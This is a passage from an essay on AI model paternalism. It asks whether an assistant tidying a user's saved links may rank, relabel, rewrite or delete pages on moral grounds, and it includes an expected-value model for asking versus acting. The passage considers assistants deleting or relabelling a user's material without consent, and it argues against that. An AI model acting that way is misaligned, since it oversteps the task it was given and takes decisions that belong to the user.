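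Other philosophers want software that tests the principles themselves. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2017) objects that Savulescu and Maslen's system is too weak to guide behavior, and proposes one that presents arguments from moral theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI would do better than human teachers only if it aimed to strengthen people's ability to decide reflectively rather than to influence their behavior directly. Lara models the assistant on Socrates, who questioned people's views, and Koralus's philosophy tutor is similar.

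An assistant needs separate consent to question a user's principles rather than just apply them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the advisor might eventually also persuade users to move towards more objective moral codes, but a user who asked for help finding free-range eggs has not agreed to that.

Filters may also narrow what people see. Someone who hides "rage politics" may miss an angry but accurate report about their own party. Because users can't see what the filter hides, they are unlikely to discover that it is too broad.

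Filtering can narrow the range of views a user sees. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify overriding the user's choice to filter. People have always limited the views they encounter, by cancelling newspapers or avoiding certain relatives, and an assistant that forced unwanted views on them would be paternalistic. A better remedy is to make the filter easy to inspect and have the user reconsider it periodically. It could show how many posts it hid each week, with a few examples, and expire after some months unless the user renewed it.

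This worry is weaker for a private folder than for a feed, because users know roughly what they saved and hidden pages still exist. The danger is greater for someone who saves material because it challenges them. A religious user who filters out atheist writing may forget, a year later, that they saved any.

### What users accept

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. They did not always think such action reduced their autonomy, so some of the resistance must have had another source, perhaps distrust of the software's competence. A companion study of 272 participants, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), found that people most often chose to delegate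 a task partially. An assistant that prepares a list and waits for approval is one form of partial delegation.

People make similar distinctions when they intervene in somebody else's choices. NHH's *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic preferences* describes an experiment in which participants could step in before another person chose between options, one of them risky. More than 85% supplied information when they could, but only about a third removed the risky option when allowed to. The pattern appears to be widespread. *Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, reports a survey of about 60,000 people in 58 countries about government policies. People generally preferred soft paternalism to hard, though preferences differed strikingly between and within countries.

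In a 2023 study, Shagun Jhaver and Amy Zhang asked 984 American adults whether social media platforms should remove hateful, violent and sexually explicit posts for everyone or let each user decide what to filter. People who supported free speech more strongly were more likely to prefer personal settings. Participants apparently did not see a personal filter as restricting anyone else's speech, which removes one of the main objections to moderation.

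None of this research covers an assistant deleting someone's own files on moral grounds. If anything, people should object more to that than to a company removing a stranger's post. But a lack of objections would not prove much. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, which reports an online experiment with 137 people in a shopping setting, starts from the concern that AI can restrict people's choices without their noticing. People normally resist when they feel their freedom shrinking, but they can't resist a restriction they are unaware of.

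A survey can't substitute for a user's consent. Even if 85% of people would welcome a warning on a betting site, a particular user may be among the other 15%. The survey gives the assistant a starting estimate of what the user would say, which is useful mainly for deciding whether to ask.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Questions take up a user's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how software could decide whether to do nothing, ask or act by comparing the expected value of each option for the user. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment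 if it was high.

A simple version of the calculation uses four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the user would approve of a change, *b* the benefit if they would, *l* the loss if they wouldn't, and *c* the cost of asking. Assume that users answer carefully and that the assistant respects the answer. The expected values are then:

- acting without asking: pb − (1 − p)l
- asking first: pb − c
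- doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than acting when the burden of asking, *c*, is less than the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*l*. It is better than doing nothing when *c* is less than the expected benefit, *pb*. Solving for *p* gives two thresholds like those in LookOut. The assistant should ask once *p* is above *c*/*b*, and act without asking only if *p* is also above 1 − *c*/*l*.

The table applies this to invented cases and measures everything in minutes of the user's time. Answering a question takes half a minute. The user has mentioned gambling debts, so the assistant estimates a 60% chance that they want the betting page removed.

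| Change | p | b | l | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge a duplicate link | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | **0.98** | 0.49 | 0 |
| Delete a betting page permanently | 0.60 | 10 | 60 | −18 | **5.5** | 0 |
| Move a betting page to a folder from which the user can restore it | 0.60 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | **5.5** | 0 |
| Delete a hunting forum permanently | 0.02 | 10 | 60 | −58.6 | −0.3 | **0** |

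The assistant should merge the duplicate, ask about the betting page and leave the hunting forum alone. It could permanently delete something without asking only if it were more than 99% sure the user would approve. If the user can easily undo the change, that threshold falls to 75%.

Reversibility therefore makes unrequested action much easier to justify, perhaps too easy. At 80% confidence, moving the betting page without asking is worth 7.6 minutes, and asking first is worth 7.5. Asking scores lower because the calculation includes only its value in finding out what the user wants. On Shiffrin's view, the assistant wrongs users by taking a decision that belongs to them, even if it guesses correctly. Suppose we subtract one minute from the value of each unrequested moral change for the user's loss of control, whether or not they approve. Acting is then worth 6.6 minutes, and asking is better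 again. Someone who thinks consent is a strict requirement would use the calculation only to choose between asking and doing nothing.

The estimate of *p* is also less reliable for moral matters than for meetings. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and LookOut could learn from whether the user then opened the calendar. An assistant gets little such feedback about a user's view of hunting. When few links deserve removal, even an accurate assistant will wrongly remove many.

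Consent means little if an assistant asks for it so often that users stop reading the requests. OpenAI warns in the 2025 Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues suggests that most users ignore such requests, since only 17% of its participants paid attention to the permissions an Android phone displayed when they installed an app.

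If a user approves a share *q* of requests without reading them, asking is worth pb − q(1 − p)l − c. For the permanent deletion of the betting page, this is 5.5 − 24q, which is negative when *q* is above about 23%. A user who approves a quarter of requests unread would therefore be better off if the assistant left the page alone and never asked. This is another reason to offer only reversible changes, because the user then loses two minutes to a careless "yes" instead of an hour.

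Asking about pages as a group saves time, because one question about 100 betting pages takes hardly longer than a question about one. But the assistant shouldn't ask about every subject that somebody might object to. A user who reads "Would you like me to remove the hunting forum?" will reasonably hear disapproval in it, and the assistant should count that as a drawback of asking, along with the time it takes.

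Horvitz's design also handled silence well. If the user didn't respond to LookOut's offer of help, the program apologised and withdrew. An assistant that treated an unanswered question as a "yes" would repeat the Post Office's mistake in *Lamont*. LookOut also waited until the user had probably finished reading the message before interrupting, and it let users set the two thresholds themselves.

### Children and their guardians

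Young children can't give informed consent to much, so parents decide for them. In *Rowan*, the Supreme Court let householders block mail to children at home, and a parent can similarly tell an assistant to hide betting sites from a nine-year-old. The developer can reasonably turn on some filters by default for young children, as long as parents know about them and can change them.

A parent's authority shrinks as the child grows up. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child ties parental guidance to the child's "evolving capacities" and gives children rights to privacy and to seek information. A 16-year-old who saves pages about contraception, or about leaving their parents' religion, has a serious interest in keeping them. A filter for sexual content could also hide advice for victims of abuse, and in some families the abuser controls the settings.

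In August 2021, Apple announced a feature called Communication Safety, together with a plan to scan photos for abuse images. When a child receives or tries to send a picture that appears to contain nudity, the phone blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help. The phone analyzes the pictures itself, and Apple does not see them. As first announced, the feature would also have notified parents if a child under 13 viewed or sent the picture despite the warning. Critics warned that this could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents, and Apple dropped the notifications before releasing the feature that December. In 2023 it turned the feature on by default for children under 13 and offered adults a similar warning that they could turn on themselves.

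The released version is a good model for assistants. It worked openly, kept the picture, and let the child ask a trusted adult for help without reporting the child to anyone. Its main weakness is that software can mistake an innocent picture for a nude one, but the child then only has to tap the screen, whereas the father who photographed his son for a doctor lost his whole account.

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the model should offer safer alternatives, encourage teenagers to involve trusted adults when there is a credible risk, and refuse to help them conceal harm. These principles cover what the model writes or declines to write. They don't permit it to go through a teenager's diary and remove things. A parent who wants something removed from a diary should have to raise it with the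 teenager. If the assistant removed it instead, the teenager would learn that it can't be trusted with anything private.

### The saved links, operation by operation

The user with 2,000 saved links has asked the assistant only to tidy them. The table shows what the assistant may do on that request alone, and what it may do if the user agrees to sorting on moral grounds.

| Operation | With only "tidy my links" | With consent to moral sorting |
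|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Sort by subject, date or title | Put betting pages last, and show that it has done so |
| Labelling | Add neutral subject tags to every page they fit | Use any words the user chooses, including "harmful" |
| Rewriting | Correct titles that no longer match their pages | Rename pages as the user asks, and keep the old titles |
| Removing | Merge exact duplicates | Remove the pages the user has approved from a list, and keep a copy |
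| Declining | Leave pages unsorted, and tell the user which | Refuse to apply a standard, and tell the user |

The competing moral views agree most clearly about removal. Even the writers most willing to interfere with people's choices offer no good argument for deleting a competent adult's links without consent. Mill, Shiffrin and Quong would all object to it. A soft paternalist would first ask whether the user understands the risk. Conly accepts bans, but only if they work, and deleting a bookmark hardly prevents gambling when the user can find the site with one search. George and Devlin defended enforcing morality by law, but their arguments don't give a software company authority over a user's folder.

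A hard paternalist may still want the assistant to delete a compulsive gambler's gambling bookmarks after the gambler has been asked and has refused. The argument would be serious if deleting them could prevent ruin, but someone determined to bet doesn't need a bookmark. A bank could do far more by blocking gambling payments, preferably at the gambler's request.

*Rewriting* without consent is nearly as hard to defend. If the assistant changes "Good odds" to "Betting site (avoid)", it replaces the user's words with its own opinion. In the standard example of epistemic paternalism, from Goldman, judges withhold evidence from jurors but don't alter it.

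The views differ more over *ranking*. Thaler and Sunstein would let an assistant move betting pages down for a user who already wants to quit. That user would probably agree if asked, so the dispute is only about whether the assistant should ask first, which would take half a minute. A moral paternalist might also move the pages down for a user who is happy to keep betting, but Thaler and Sunstein would not.

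Descriptive labels, such as "accepts bets", need the least consent, but the assistant should add evaluative labels only if the user asks for them. The assistant can decline a task without consent, though it will rarely have a good reason to decline to sort bookmarks. But it should refuse to help with content that seriously threatens other people.

The assistant would merge the duplicates and sort the pages into folders with plain names such as "Recipes", "Hunting" and "Gambling". It would isolate any page that tries to install malware and tell the user about it. It would put the extremist sites the researcher saved in a folder named after their subject, and the pirated-book links in "Books". It might add one line to its report offering to hide or separate any subject the user names.

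Users would respond to that offer differently. The believer might ask the assistant to delete the gambling pages except for six saved for a talk. The recovering gambler might ask for a block with a 48-hour delay, but keep the page for closing a betting account. The hunter would probably ignore the offer, and would find the forum in the folder marked "Hunting".
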